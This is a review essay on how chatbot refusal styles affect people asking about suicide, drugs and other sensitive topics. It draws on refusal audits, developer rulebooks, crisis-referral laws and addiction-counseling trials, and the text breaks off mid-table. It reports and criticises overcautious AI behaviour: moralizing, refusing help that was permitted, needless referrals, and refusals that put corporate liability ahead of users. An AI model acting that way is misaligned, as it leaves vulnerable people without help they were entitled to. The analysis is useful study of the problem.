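# Do redirecting and moralizing refusals help or harm people who seek sensitive help?

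## What is a refusal style, and what counts as harm?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce writing. Developers train them to decline certain requests, mainly those whose answers could help someone hurt themselves or another person. Questions about suicide, self-harm, drugs, sex and abuse often come close to what the chatbots are trained to decline, and some of the people who ask them are already in danger. These people may get a lecture, a phone number, a breathing exercise or a one-sentence refusal instead of an answer.

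A system's refusal style consists of the reason it gives, its tone and whatever it offers instead. Researchers disagree about what counts as a refusal. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 chatbot users and 21 mental health professionals and interviewed 16 of them. They count any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the user could expect, even one that gently changes the subject. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort refusals with tools from the linguistics of politeness. They consider only what the reply delivers, so if a chatbot announces a refusal but then answers anyway, they code it as compliance.

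### Four refusal styles and the partial answer

A moralizing refusal presents the request or the person making it as wrong, for example by calling the request unethical. Li and colleagues distinguish it from a refusal based on the system's own rules, such as "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that", which attributes the obstacle to the developer instead of faulting the user. A refusal that opens with an apology can still moralize. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analyzed the language of chatbot refusals and found that, after apologizing, the chatbots advised users about what is "important" and "not appropriate".

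A bare decline, such as "I can't help with that," gives no reason, referral or alternative. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared factual, diverting and opinionated denials with this baseline, and participants found the bare decline the most frustrating.

A referral is a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation, such as a doctor or a crisis line. Developers often treat referral as a goal in itself. For example, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to guide people toward friends, family or a mental health professional "when appropriate".

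A prescribed alternative is an activity or goal that the system proposes in place of what the person asked for, such as "Take a walk outside," which one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees had encountered. Such proposals can be hard to distinguish from moralizing. Li and colleagues call an alternative a "normative suggestion" when the reply frames it as morally better than the original request. Their two human coders agreed closely on features of this kind. But when Claude Opus 4.8 applied the same codebook, it recognized only 6 of the 20 replies that the humans had marked as normative suggestions and coded the other 14 as plain alternatives. An automated grader may therefore count a reply as helpful when a human reader would take it as a reproach.

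A partial answer is an alternative to all four. It gives general, safe information and withholds the dangerous detail. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to respond this way, and call the result a safe completion. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, call a similar reply partial compliance, but they mean a deliberately vague reply that looks cooperative and contains no sign of refusal. In a safe completion, the model can state openly what it is leaving out, as GPT-5 does in one sample reply before giving general guidance. This difference matters when the question is about safety, because a reader may mistake a vague answer for a complete one.

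These styles can hurt for different reasons. Li and colleagues use the idea of "face", the self-image people try to maintain in front of others. Criticism threatens the wish to be valued, while suggestions threaten the wish to act without interference, so someone who doesn't mind a lecture may still resent being told to take a walk.

Suppose a person who has had a few drinks and cannot sleep asks a chatbot late at night whether they can take one of their prescribed sedatives. The replies below are invented.

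| Style | A reply in that style |
|---|---|
| Moralizing refusal | "Mixing alcohol and sedatives is irresponsible. I won't encourage that kind of behavior." |
| Bare decline | "I can't help with that." |
| Referral | "I can't advise you on this. Please speak to your doctor or a pharmacist." |
| Prescribed alternative | "Let's find a healthier way to wind down. Try a warm shower and ten minutes of slow breathing." |
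| Partial answer | "Don't take it tonight. Alcohol and sedatives both slow your breathing, and together they slow it more. If you have already taken one, stop drinking and don't stay alone. If you become very drowsy or your breathing slows, call emergency services." |

Only the partial answer contains the fact the person needs, and it doesn't say how much of each substance a body can tolerate. The referral is sound advice, but the office may be closed. The shower might help the person sleep, but if it doesn't, the pills are still there. However, someone considering suicide would read the warning about breathing quite differently from someone who only wants to sleep, and the chatbot may be unable to tell which one is asking.

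Real replies seldom use only one style. Li and colleagues note that many combine ethical language, talk of policy, redirection and safer alternatives. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), has good and bad examples of such mixtures. In one, a user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl, a very strong opioid, twice a week. Both sample replies describe the risk of overdose and addiction. In the bad one, the model begins by saying it can't "in good conscience" endorse the drug. In the good one, it passes no judgment and ends by suggesting a healthcare provider or a support group.

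In another example, a user writes that they might kill themselves. OpenAI marks three replies as violations: a curt referral to a therapist and a crisis line, a reminder to stay positive, and a change of subject. The approved reply also contains a crisis line, but it comes after several sentences that acknowledge the person's pain. A referral can therefore be part of a reply that OpenAI recommends or one that it forbids, and a study that only counts referrals won't distinguish the two. OpenAI gives no outcome data for either kind of reply.

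### The ladder of outcomes

A refusal harms someone if another reply, one that the system could have given, would have left that person better off. The comparison is easy to forget. A referral that nobody follows does no damage next to a bare decline, but it may do a good deal next to a plain warning. "Better off" can also mean several things, which form a ladder. For the sleepless drinker the rungs look like this:

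1. The user's rating: the person calls the reply helpful, or shaming.
2. Staying in the conversation: the person writes again instead of closing the window.
3. Contacting help: the person phones a pharmacist, a friend or a crisis line.
4. Changed behavior: the pill stays in the bottle, tonight and on later nights.
5. Injury or death: the person wakes up well, or needs an ambulance, or dies.

Much of the technical work on refusals does not reach even the lowest rung. Yuan and colleagues train a model with the reward *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores how helpful a reply is and *s* scores how well it follows the safety policy, each from 0 to 1. A reply that clearly breaks the policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A reply can get a high *h* indirectly, by offering good alternatives that support the user's "underlying well-being and goals." But another model estimates both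 scores from the prompt and the reply. No users take part, so the scores don't measure what a person does after reading the reply.

People's ratings can favor harmful replies. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 participants to judge prewritten replies while playing an assigned role, and the participants preferred full compliance whether the role was harmless or malicious. A chatbot that gave dangerous details to everyone would do very well on ratings like these.

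A refusal that upsets someone at first can later seem helpful to them. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had been angry and sad when the chatbot sent him elsewhere, but later said, "Looking back, ChatGPT did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance." He thought living ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center had helped change his mind. Survey participants also expected refusals to have better effects in the long term (4.07 on average) than in the short term (3.49), on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. They were judging written scenarios, mostly taken from online complaints, so their ratings are weak evidence of how refusals actually affect people.

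Whether a person stays in the conversation is hard to interpret. They may keep typing because they are opening up or because they would rather not wake a friend, and they may leave to call someone. Contact with a service is a more promising measure, but a call can end while the person is still on hold, and those who call after a referral may be the ones who would have called anyway.

How much people change their behavior may not match how much their risk of injury changes. Someone who still drinks every night but stops adding a sedative has changed little but removed a serious danger. Giving up opioids for a month is a much bigger change, but it lowers tolerance, so a person who relapses is in more danger from their old dose than before.

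Studies cluster on the lower rungs mainly because outcomes on the higher rungs require far more participants. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two refusal styles at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference is half a point on a seven-point rating scale, with a spread like the one in Tang and colleagues' survey, they need about 200 people per group. If they instead measure deaths, and 1 user in 10,000 would die within a year but the better style prevents a quarter of those deaths, they need about 2.2 million people per group. These figures are only illustrative, but under any plausible assumptions the study of deaths would still need many more people.

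### Three older fields

For the upper rungs one has to look at research on people who deal with people.

Harm reduction aims to lower the damage done by a risky behavior without requiring the person to stop it. The field developed around drug use and HIV in the 1980s. Its workers hand out sterile syringes and naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. They also test drugs for contaminants and, in some cities, supervise people while they inject. Researchers mostly study people who currently use drugs, often clients of these services, and measure syringe sharing, infections, overdoses and deaths. Random assignment is often impractical or unethical, so much of the evidence is observational. Of the five replies, the partial answer most resembles this approach.

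Safe messaging is a set of guidelines to help journalists, filmmakers, schools and people who post online discuss suicide without encouraging imitation. The guidelines advise against describing methods or giving romantic or single-cause explanations, and they recommend showing where to find help and how others have coped. Researchers in this field study audiences, sometimes whole countries. They check how closely news coverage follows the guidelines, count suicides in the weeks after a prominent story, or ask readers about suicidal thoughts before and after an article. They study messages that each reach many people, whereas a chatbot writes its reply for one person who has asked.

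A brief intervention is a short, structured conversation, often 5 to 30 minutes long, meant to change a risky behavior, most often heavy drinking. Typically, a patient comes to a clinic or emergency room for some other reason, a questionnaire reveals the drinking, and a doctor, nurse or counselor talks it over with them. Many brief interventions use motivational interviewing, a counseling method that draws out the person's own reasons for change and avoids confrontation. Researchers have run many randomized trials of brief interventions. They usually ask participants some months later how much they drink, and sometimes also count injuries or hospital visits. These conversations are closer in length and purpose to an exchange with a chatbot than anything in the other two fields.

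### What carries over to chatbots

Anonymity affects what people disclose and how others can respond. A user told Tang and colleagues that he could be more honest with a model because he did not have to think about what somebody else would think. Contempt from a machine might therefore hurt less than contempt from a doctor, but it might also hurt more. One therapist expected a hopeless person to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Trials with human counselors cannot settle which is right. Hotlines also offer some anonymity, though another user avoided the American crisis line 988 because, she said, it had once checked her location.

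A clinician's brief intervention ends and the patient goes home, but a chatbot is, in OpenAI's words, "always-available". A person can reword a refused question within seconds, or ask it again every night for months. Trials of one conversation with one counselor do not show how a twentieth refusal affects someone, or how a first refusal does after months of friendly talk. Web pages are always available too, but they do not reply, and few readers feel betrayed by one.

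Clinicians can also repair the damage. A professional in the same study described clients who are furious when she has to report their suicidal intent and vow to tell her nothing more. Because she sees them again, she can rebuild their trust. A chatbot usually has no information about what happened after a refusal unless the user returns and reports it. Its developer usually has little more, whereas clinical trial researchers can phone participants six months later.

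A chatbot also can't observe the person it is talking to. A clinician can hear slurred speech, and asks about a suicide plan, the means to carry it out and earlier attempts. One professional said she would respond to a request for methamphetamine by asking, "what are you seeking from this?" Anthropic, the developer of Claude, acknowledges that users' intentions in conversations about suicide are often "genuinely ambiguous". Chatbots therefore overestimate risk in some cases and underestimate it in others. When one user in Tang and colleagues' study mused that alcohol tired him more as he aged, the chatbot said that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. Chatbots could partly overcome this limit by asking a question before refusing, as several of the users wanted, but they would still be unable to verify the answer.

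The participants also differ. People in clinical trials have usually reached a clinic and agreed to take part, while many of the users in Tang and colleagues' study had turned to chatbots because they distrusted professional care or could not get it.

How well findings about human helpers apply to chatbots depends on what produced them. A warning that alcohol and sedatives slow breathing is equally true from a person or a chatbot. Tone probably affects chatbot users in the same direction, though perhaps not by the same amount, because they know that no human is judging them. Findings that depend on a second appointment or on giving someone a physical item apply least. For example, a chatbot can explain where to get naloxone but can't hand it to a drug user as a harm reduction worker can.

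## How do today's models refuse sensitive requests?

When a recent model refuses a harmful request, it usually gives an ethical reason and suggests something else it could do. The most detailed evidence comes from an audit that Li and colleagues published in August 2026. They sent 200 prompts to 12 models, testing four of them both with and without extended reasoning before the reply, and collected 3,200 replies. The newest models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, date from early 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by November, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, so the audit is a little behind what people now use.

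The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a test set of harmful requests (132 prompts), and a large collection of real conversations with chatbots (68). Llama Guard 3, a program that classifies unsafe text, sorted them into 14 kinds of harm, and the researchers kept only those it labeled unsafe.

The coding scheme has three layers. The coder first decides whether the reply delivers what the user asked for in full, in part or not at all. If it delivers nothing, the coder records the main reason given, which can be none, a lack of ability, the company's rules or ethics. The third layer covers the refusal's wording, including whether it is open or implied and which of 11 features it contains, such as an apology, a criticism or an alternative. Another model, GPT-5.5, coded all 3,200 replies. On a sample that two people had also coded, it matched them on the reason in 94% of refusals and on criticism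 of the request in 91%. It matched them less often on alternatives that carry a moral reproach (81%), so the figures for those are less reliable.

### Reasons, apologies and alternatives

The models refused 77% of the time and complied at least partly 21% of the time. In the remaining 2%, a filter blocked the reply, so the user would have seen no text. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% cited an inability to help.

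The 23% of refusals that give no reason come mostly from three older models, GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Without these models, the share with no reason falls to 9% and the share with an ethical reason rises to 84%. Refusals without a reason are counted as "bare" even if they offer support. One coded example expresses sympathy and recommends a helpline but never explains why the model won't answer.

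The label "ethical" is also broad. It covers any appeal to harm or illegality, including the sentence "I cannot provide instructions on how to harm yourself," which few readers would call a lecture. A better guide to moralizing is what Li and colleagues call "negative stance," a feature found only in refusals that present the request or its purpose as wrong. The table gives the percentage of each model's refusals that had each feature.

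| Model | No reason | Apology | Negative stance | Offers other help | Gives other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 94 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 40 | 55 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 4 | 61 | 85 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 40 | 88 | 76 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 78 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 82 | 71 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 91 | 13 | 67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 10 | 25 | 78 | 56 | 33 |

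GPT-4o apologized in nearly every refusal, typically with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", and almost never criticized anyone. GPT-5.3 rarely apologizes and criticizes the request in most of its refusals. Anthropic's models ended up refusing in a similar way but started differently. Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, was already judgmental, but it apologized in more than 90% of its refusals. By early 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologized in only 0% to 4% of refusals.

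Li and colleagues do not know whether the companies intended to reduce apologies. Training a model to sound decisive may make it apologize less as a side effect, and an apology that appeared in nine out of ten refusals was probably not comforting many people. They are concerned that nothing replaced the apologies. Expressions of empathy or agreement did not become consistently more common, and none of the 16 models ever hedged a refusal.

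Alternatives became more common in refusals from OpenAI's models. Across all the models, 55% of refusals offered some other help and 39% gave it, with some doing both. Many replies that OpenAI would call safe completions fall into that 39%, because a reply that withholds the requested content but supplies safety information still counts as a refusal in this scheme. An offer alone may not help someone in danger, who may not write a second message. GPT-5.3 offered other help more often than GPT-5 did, but gave it much less often.

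Model size and reasoning explain little of this. Turning on the reasoning mode changed the frequency of the wording features by about two percentage points on average. The pattern also held when the researchers repeated the test with 13 of the models and a partly different set of 262 prompts.

### Replies about suicide and self-harm

The models' refusals on this subject had more empathy and apology, and less criticism, than their refusals on any other, but about 40% still took a negative stance. Li and colleagues find this worrying because people with suicidal thoughts often already feel ashamed, and under British clinical guidance on self-harm, staff should be nonjudgmental.

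The 40% figure is somewhat uncertain because only 15 of the 200 prompts concerned suicide or self-harm. The 16 models gave 240 replies to those prompts, of which roughly 220 were refusals and perhaps 90 contained criticism. A different 15 prompts might give a noticeably different rate. For any single model, one reply moves the figure by about seven points, so the audit can't show which model criticizes suicidal users least often.

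What counts as criticism is also debatable. In one example coded as a negative stance, an older model calls self-harm "a destructive behavior" and says it isn't a healthy way to cope. A nurse might say much the same to a patient without meaning to criticize, though the patient might still feel criticized. So the 40% includes both open condemnation and plain, if tactless, health advice.

Some replies coded as empathetic were hardly kind. When users asked for help with a violent or sexual crime, models sometimes expressed concern about their "strong urges" or suggested a mental health professional. Li and colleagues argue that such a reply treats the request as a symptom and may insult the user as much as a lecture would. Their examples involve serious crimes, where insulting the user is not the main concern. But telling someone who asked about drug safety to seek addiction treatment can also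 imply that their question is a symptom.

The larger limitation is that every prompt was chosen for being harmful. Most people who seek sensitive help ask other things, such as whether a dose is dangerous, how to tell a partner about an infection, or what to do after an assault. A model that lectures someone who asks for help with a crime may still answer a worried drug user well. The closest category is specialized advice, which includes medical questions, and the models refused only 47% of those prompts. Llama 3.1 70B refused 80% and GPT-4o 20%, but the category again had only ten prompts. Li and colleagues also studied only text, with one prompt and one reply each time, so they have no data on whether readers felt judged or did anything differently afterward.

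### What developers ask for

On paper, the two developers whose rules are easiest to compare both oppose lecturing. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution describes the character and priorities the company wants Claude to have. It lists lecturing or moralizing when nobody asked among the typical failures of an overcautious model, along with adding needless caveats and assuming bad intentions on thin evidence. Claude does not always have to explain a refusal, but it should make clear what it won't help with so that the user can look elsewhere. If someone's life is at risk, Claude should point them to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business that deployed it has instructed otherwise.

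Anthropic also lets users limit referrals. By default, Claude may suggest professional help when someone talks about personal struggles, but users can ask it to stop if there are no signs of risk. Someone who already has a therapist, or who has tried several and given up, can turn the suggestion off. The exception for risk is sensible, but it means people in the most danger can't opt out.

OpenAI's rules have changed more. In its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to refuse neutrally and briefly, usually in one sentence, without preaching or assuming that the user meant harm. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the same version also told models not to encourage self-harm and to support users in mental health discussions. Users and businesses could change the rule on support, which was a default, but not the rule on self-harm.

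The October 2025 version shows how such a ranking can lead to refusals. OpenAI wanted people to have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" and said it preferred flexible guidelines to avoid being paternalistic. But it also told the model to "default to inaction" if two rules of the highest rank conflicted, and for a chatbot, inaction generally means refusing. That default is reasonable for a request about weapons, but it's less obviously safe for a person who has already swallowed something and wants to know whether to worry.

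On October 29, 2026, OpenAI replaced this with a new version built around five values, including care, human agency and harm minimization, and retired most of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A model can infer from "care" and "human agency" that it should not scold people, but also from "harm minimization" that it should warn them at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, which suggests that the rewrite alone won't change refusals much.

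OpenAI asks for more redirection with teenagers. Under rules it added in December 2025, when a conversation becomes risky, the model should apply stronger guardrails, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to find trusted support offline. If the danger is imminent, the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

Claude Opus 4.6 took a negative stance in 82% of its refusals and GPT-5.3 in 61%, but for most of the prompts these figures are not a fair test of whether the models follow their companies' rules. Anthropic objects to unprompted moralizing, and telling someone who asks for help with fraud that it is illegal is arguably a straight answer. The replies on suicide are a better test, and their 40% rate of criticism across the 16 models is hard to reconcile with either company's stated aims. OpenAI said in the 2025 Spec that its models did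 not yet fully reflect the rules.

GPT-4o best fits the instruction to refuse in one neutral sentence, but its refusals closely resemble the bare denial that participants in Wester and colleagues' experiment found the most frustrating. Newer models began to give reasons, but mostly ethical ones. They could instead explain why the information is dangerous ("people misjudge this dose, and the mistake can kill them") without commenting on the person who asked.

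OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behavior. OpenAI set that standard itself. It includes guiding distressed people toward real-world support, but the figure doesn't measure whether they got it.

### What the law asks for

California's Senate Bill 243 has legally required some referrals from companion chatbots since January 1, 2026. It defines these as systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some video game characters. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on how the company advertises it, so it may well cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

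An operator may let such a chatbot talk to users only if the operator has a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or mention harming themselves to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line. The operator must also publish the details of the protocol on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

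New York's law took effect earlier, in November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service when they detect them. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Neither law regulates tone. A crisis number meets the requirement whether it follows several sympathetic sentences or appears in a gray box under "I can't help with that." This is understandable, since a court can easily check whether a number appeared but would struggle to rule on warmth. As a result, though, the kind of referral that OpenAI forbids can satisfy the laws as well as the kind it recommends.

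From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many referral notices they issued and to describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts, including those that stop a chatbot from discussing suicidal ideas or actions with a user. The reports won't include how many people called after a referral, or what happened to those who didn't. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law doesn't require the chatbot's replies to be evidence-based.

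The likely result is too many referrals. If a chatbot fails to recognize a suicidal user, the company may face a lawsuit. If it shows a hotline number to a nurse, a novelist or a grieving brother, it annoys someone and adds one referral to the company's annual count. Lawmakers may think the extra referrals are worthwhile because an unneeded phone number seems harmless. It probably is, as long as the chatbot also gives the rest of the answer.

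### Why a company may refuse when an answer would help

The laws address a real failure. *The Goldilocks Zone* (Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues, 2025) tested how five AI tools answered ten suicide-related queries in early 2024. The tools were ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 for hospitals, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Some queries were copied word for word from what patients had typed into a search engine before they were hospitalized for suicidal thoughts or behavior. The researchers ran each query three times in each tool, and two clinical psychologists rated the 150 replies.

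Most replies (79%) were supportive, but only 24% contained a crisis number, 11% asked the user a question, and 4% drew on treatments known to help suicidal people, such as making a safety plan. Replies rarely combined support with practical help. The three OpenAI tools were supportive in 86 of 90 replies but never gave a hotline number, while Gemini gave one in 29 of 30 replies and was supportive in 6. These models are long out of date, and OpenAI says it has since expanded access to crisis hotlines, so the percentages describe 2024 rather than the present.

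The result of a small test in the same study holds up better today. When someone "feeling depressed" asked how to think more positively, ChatGPT gave a detailed plan based on established therapy. When the researchers changed "depressed" to "suicidal", it replied that it was not equipped to help. Yet it gave good, evidence-based advice to someone who asked how best to help a suicidal person. The model could evidently produce relevant advice, but it gave none to the suicidal user, who needed it most of the three.

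Van Meter and colleagues explain this by separating risk to the user from risk to the institution, and argue that standard replies put "corporate liability over public health." In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects search engines from liability for pages that other people wrote. The researchers argue that an AI company, by contrast, creates its chatbot's text and would be liable if that text caused harm.

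Refusing can lower a company's legal risk while raising the risk to the public, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10,000 people ask about mixing alcohol and a sedative, and a frank answer prevents 20 poisonings but contributes to one death. Weighing 20 poisonings against a death is not simple, but if even a few of them would have been fatal, a public health official would want the chatbot to answer. A company that cared only about its legal costs would still refuse all 10,000. The family of the person who died would have a transcript and could sue, but nobody would sue over the poisonings that a refusal failed to prevent, because nobody could trace them to it.

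The study's results fit this account. All eight harmful replies came from Copilot, mostly in links to other people's websites, where the legal protection is stronger. But Van Meter and colleagues inferred the motive from the replies and did not interview anyone at the companies. Early models made things up and could not reliably tell a suicidal person from a curious one, so "I'm not equipped to help" may have been partly true. A developer who worried only about users might have built the same refusals in 2024.

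OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their own interests can affect how their models respond. OpenAI's 2025 Spec listed three aims: helping users, preventing serious harm, and protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm". Anthropic's constitution likewise lets Claude consider legal, financial and reputational damage to Anthropic, but says that the company's interests should get no special weight beyond that, and that an unhelpful reply is not automatically safe. Companies also have a commercial reason not to refuse. OpenAI expects businesses that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors, and someone who gets a useless answer can open another app.

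The new laws in California and New York change the company's incentives only on crisis referrals. The operator of a companion chatbot would probably be breaking the law in both states if the chatbot answered a suicidal user today as the three OpenAI tools did in 2024, kindly but without a crisis number. Giving the number would meet the referral requirement in both states, even without a safety plan.

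## Does judging the user change behavior?

No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a moralizing or a neutral chatbot refusal and then recorded what they did next. The closest evidence comes from alcohol and drug counseling, where professionals debated for decades whether being harsh with people helps them. In their trials, harsh judgment rarely if ever helped and sometimes did harm. Chatbots are far gentler than those counselors were, so assessing milder disapproval also requires evidence on how people react to bossy messages and how stigma affects people who need help.

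### Two counseling styles, 42 drinkers

In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), Miller, Benefield and Tonigan offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session checkup, in which a counselor discusses the results of an assessment of the client's drinking. They randomly assigned each person to a confrontational version, a client-centered version or a waiting list. The same counselors delivered both versions (Miller and Rose, *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, 2009). In the confrontational version, the counselors tried to persuade clients that they needed to change and challenged them when they resisted. In the client-centered version, the counselors listened, reflected back what they heard and drew out the client's own concerns. Both groups got feedback on their drinking, so the two versions differed mainly in the counselors' manner.

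In a trial comparing client-centered and confrontational counseling, drinking fell by 57% overall within six weeks, and the reduction lasted for a year. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) gives reductions of 69% for the client-centered group and 41% for the confrontational group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 14 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for two conversations. The results are therefore compatible with confrontation being much worse for drinking, or no worse at all.

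In the conversations themselves, clients in the client-centered group voiced about half as much resistance and about twice as many arguments for changing as clients in the confrontational group. Clients were randomly assigned to a style, so it is reasonable to conclude that style caused the difference.

The trial's most striking result came from coding what counselors did on the audiotapes. The more a counselor had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (*r* = .65). Confrontation statistically accounts for 42% of the variation in later drinking (.65 squared). That is a very large share for two sessions, and there are good reasons to expect the true figure to be lower. Even if all 42 clients entered the calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about .43 to .80. Confrontation was also the only counselor behavior that predicted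 drinking, and the strongest of several correlations in a small sample tends to be exaggerated. Most importantly, clients were randomly assigned to a counseling style but not to an amount of confrontation, so confrontation may not have caused the difference in drinking.

### Harsher methods in other trials

White and Miller reviewed four decades of research and found no clinical trial showing that confrontational counseling works. They are not neutral, since William Miller led the 1993 trial and developed motivational interviewing as an alternative to confrontation. Theirs is also a narrative review, so they decided how much weight to give each trial. Still, they cite many failures, and some of the researchers involved had expected confrontation to succeed.

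In one trial, a veterans' hospital in Dallas randomly assigned 137 older patients to one of two inpatient alcohol programs. Staff in one program were empathic and tried to build patients' self-esteem, while staff in the other confronted patients with their past failures and current problems. After a year, the abstinence rate was more than twice as high in the empathic program. The programs may have differed in more than tone, so we can't attribute the whole difference to tone.

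Other trials suggest that confrontation leads patients to quit treatment. When a treatment program showed patients videotapes of themselves drunk, 56% dropped out, compared with 10% of the control group. In another trial, patients dropped out of a confrontational group at four times the rate of those in a behavioral therapy group. Chatbot users can leave a conversation much more easily than patients can leave treatment.

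Judging people may mostly harm those who already think badly of themselves. A Canadian trial randomly assigned 100 offenders with drug or alcohol problems to the usual institutional treatment or to eight weeks of confrontational group therapy. The therapy made no difference overall, but offenders with low self-esteem were more likely to reoffend if they had received it. This is a subgroup result from a small trial, so it is tentative evidence.

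"Confrontation" in this literature could be brutal. White and Miller quote a medical director who told an executive to "Shut up and listen" on the grounds that alcoholics are liars. Some residential programs shaved people's heads or made them wear signs. A chatbot that calls a plan "irresponsible" is much milder and may well do much less harm.

A milder case is the victim impact panel, where convicted drunk drivers listen to people whose lives a drunk driver has devastated. The panels rely more on stories than insults, but offenders generally said in exit interviews that they felt ashamed, guilty and humiliated. In one trial, judges randomly assigned offenders to attend a panel or not. The panels had no effect on first offenders, and repeat offenders who attended reoffended more often than those who didn't. White and Miller take this as evidence that making people feel bad doesn't make them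 change. That is plausible, though the trial tested the panels as a whole and not the effect of shame alone.

### Who provokes whom?

The correlation of .65 could reflect clients' reluctance to stop drinking rather than an effect of confrontation. A client who doesn't want to stop will argue with the counselor, who will become exasperated and confront them. That client will probably also be drinking more a year later, whatever the counselor did.

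A client's resistance can make a practitioner more confrontational. In a role-play experiment at a training workshop, 32 health practitioners each interviewed an actor playing a smoker. The researchers randomly assigned practitioners to interviews in which the actor showed either a lot of resistance or very little. Practitioners who faced the resistant smoker had a median confrontation score of 2, compared with 0 for the others. Miller (2006) titled his comment on the experiment *Confrontation and resistance as chicken and egg*.

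Experimental evidence also supports the other direction. In *Therapist Behavior as a Determinant for Client Noncompliance*, Patterson and Forgatch (1985) had therapists repeatedly switch teaching and confronting on and off with the same client. Clients became less cooperative when the therapist taught and confronted. So each side can provoke the other, and White and Miller describe a trap in which an accused client gets defensive, the counselor takes the defensiveness as proof of denial, and the next accusation is harsher. A chatbot could fall into the same pattern if it lectures a user, the user objects, and it treats the objection as a sign of bad intent.

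Larger samples suggest a weaker link between confrontation and later outcomes than the 1993 trial found. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of whom used alcohol or drugs and were not seeking treatment. Counselors who more often did things that motivational interviewing discourages heard more arguments against change from their clients (*r* = .16), and clients who made more of those arguments had worse outcomes later (*r* = .19). Multiplying the two correlations gives about .03, a rough estimate of how strongly such behavior is tied to later outcomes through what the client says. Confrontation could do harm in other ways, but this estimate is far below the .65 from the 1993 trial.

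The counselors in the meta-analysis were trained and closely supervised, so they seldom confronted anyone, which made the effects of confrontation hard to study. Magill and colleagues also had to count confrontations, warnings and unsolicited advice together, so their result can't show whether clients object to being blamed, being told about a danger, or getting advice they hadn't asked for.

Early findings on empathy were also stronger than later ones. In an early study that Miller and Rose recount, supervisors ranked nine counselors by how well they understood their clients, and the ranking predicted clients' drinking six months later with a correlation of .82. Magill and colleagues found no reliable link between empathy and outcome. Nearly all their counselors were empathetic, which makes a correlation hard to detect, but small early studies of counselor style do seem to have overestimated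 its effect.

Developers could determine the direction of cause and effect more easily for chatbots than anyone could for counselors. They could randomly give users who ask the same question one of two differently worded refusals, before the users have had a chance to argue.

### Reactance

Judgment could backfire by provoking reactance, the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. Rains's 2013 meta-analysis supported measuring reactance as a blend of anger and negative thoughts about the message. Someone who feels reactance may reject advice they agree with, because following it would mean giving in.

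The effect is real but not large. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), a set of meta-analyses covering 33 studies, found that forceful, controlling language produced more anger than milder language (*r* = .21) and that angrier people were less persuaded (*r* = −.23). *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined health studies with 10,658 participants and found a broadly similar pattern, but results varied a good deal between studies. Age, gender and the type of sample all made a difference.

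Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested reactance to a chatbot. They asked 158 Americans to imagine two everyday situations, such as wanting fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure had led them to resolve to eat better. Each participant told a chatbot about the plan, and it tried to talk them out of it in one of three styles. In the direct style, the chatbot gave orders ("You should not eat..."). In the polite style, it made suggestions. In the third, it seemed to let a criticism slip out before correcting itself, for example by calling a meal "perhaps not the most health-conscious choice." Participants rated the messages from 1 to 7 and described how the reply had affected their plan.

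| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | Would change the plan | Plan unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
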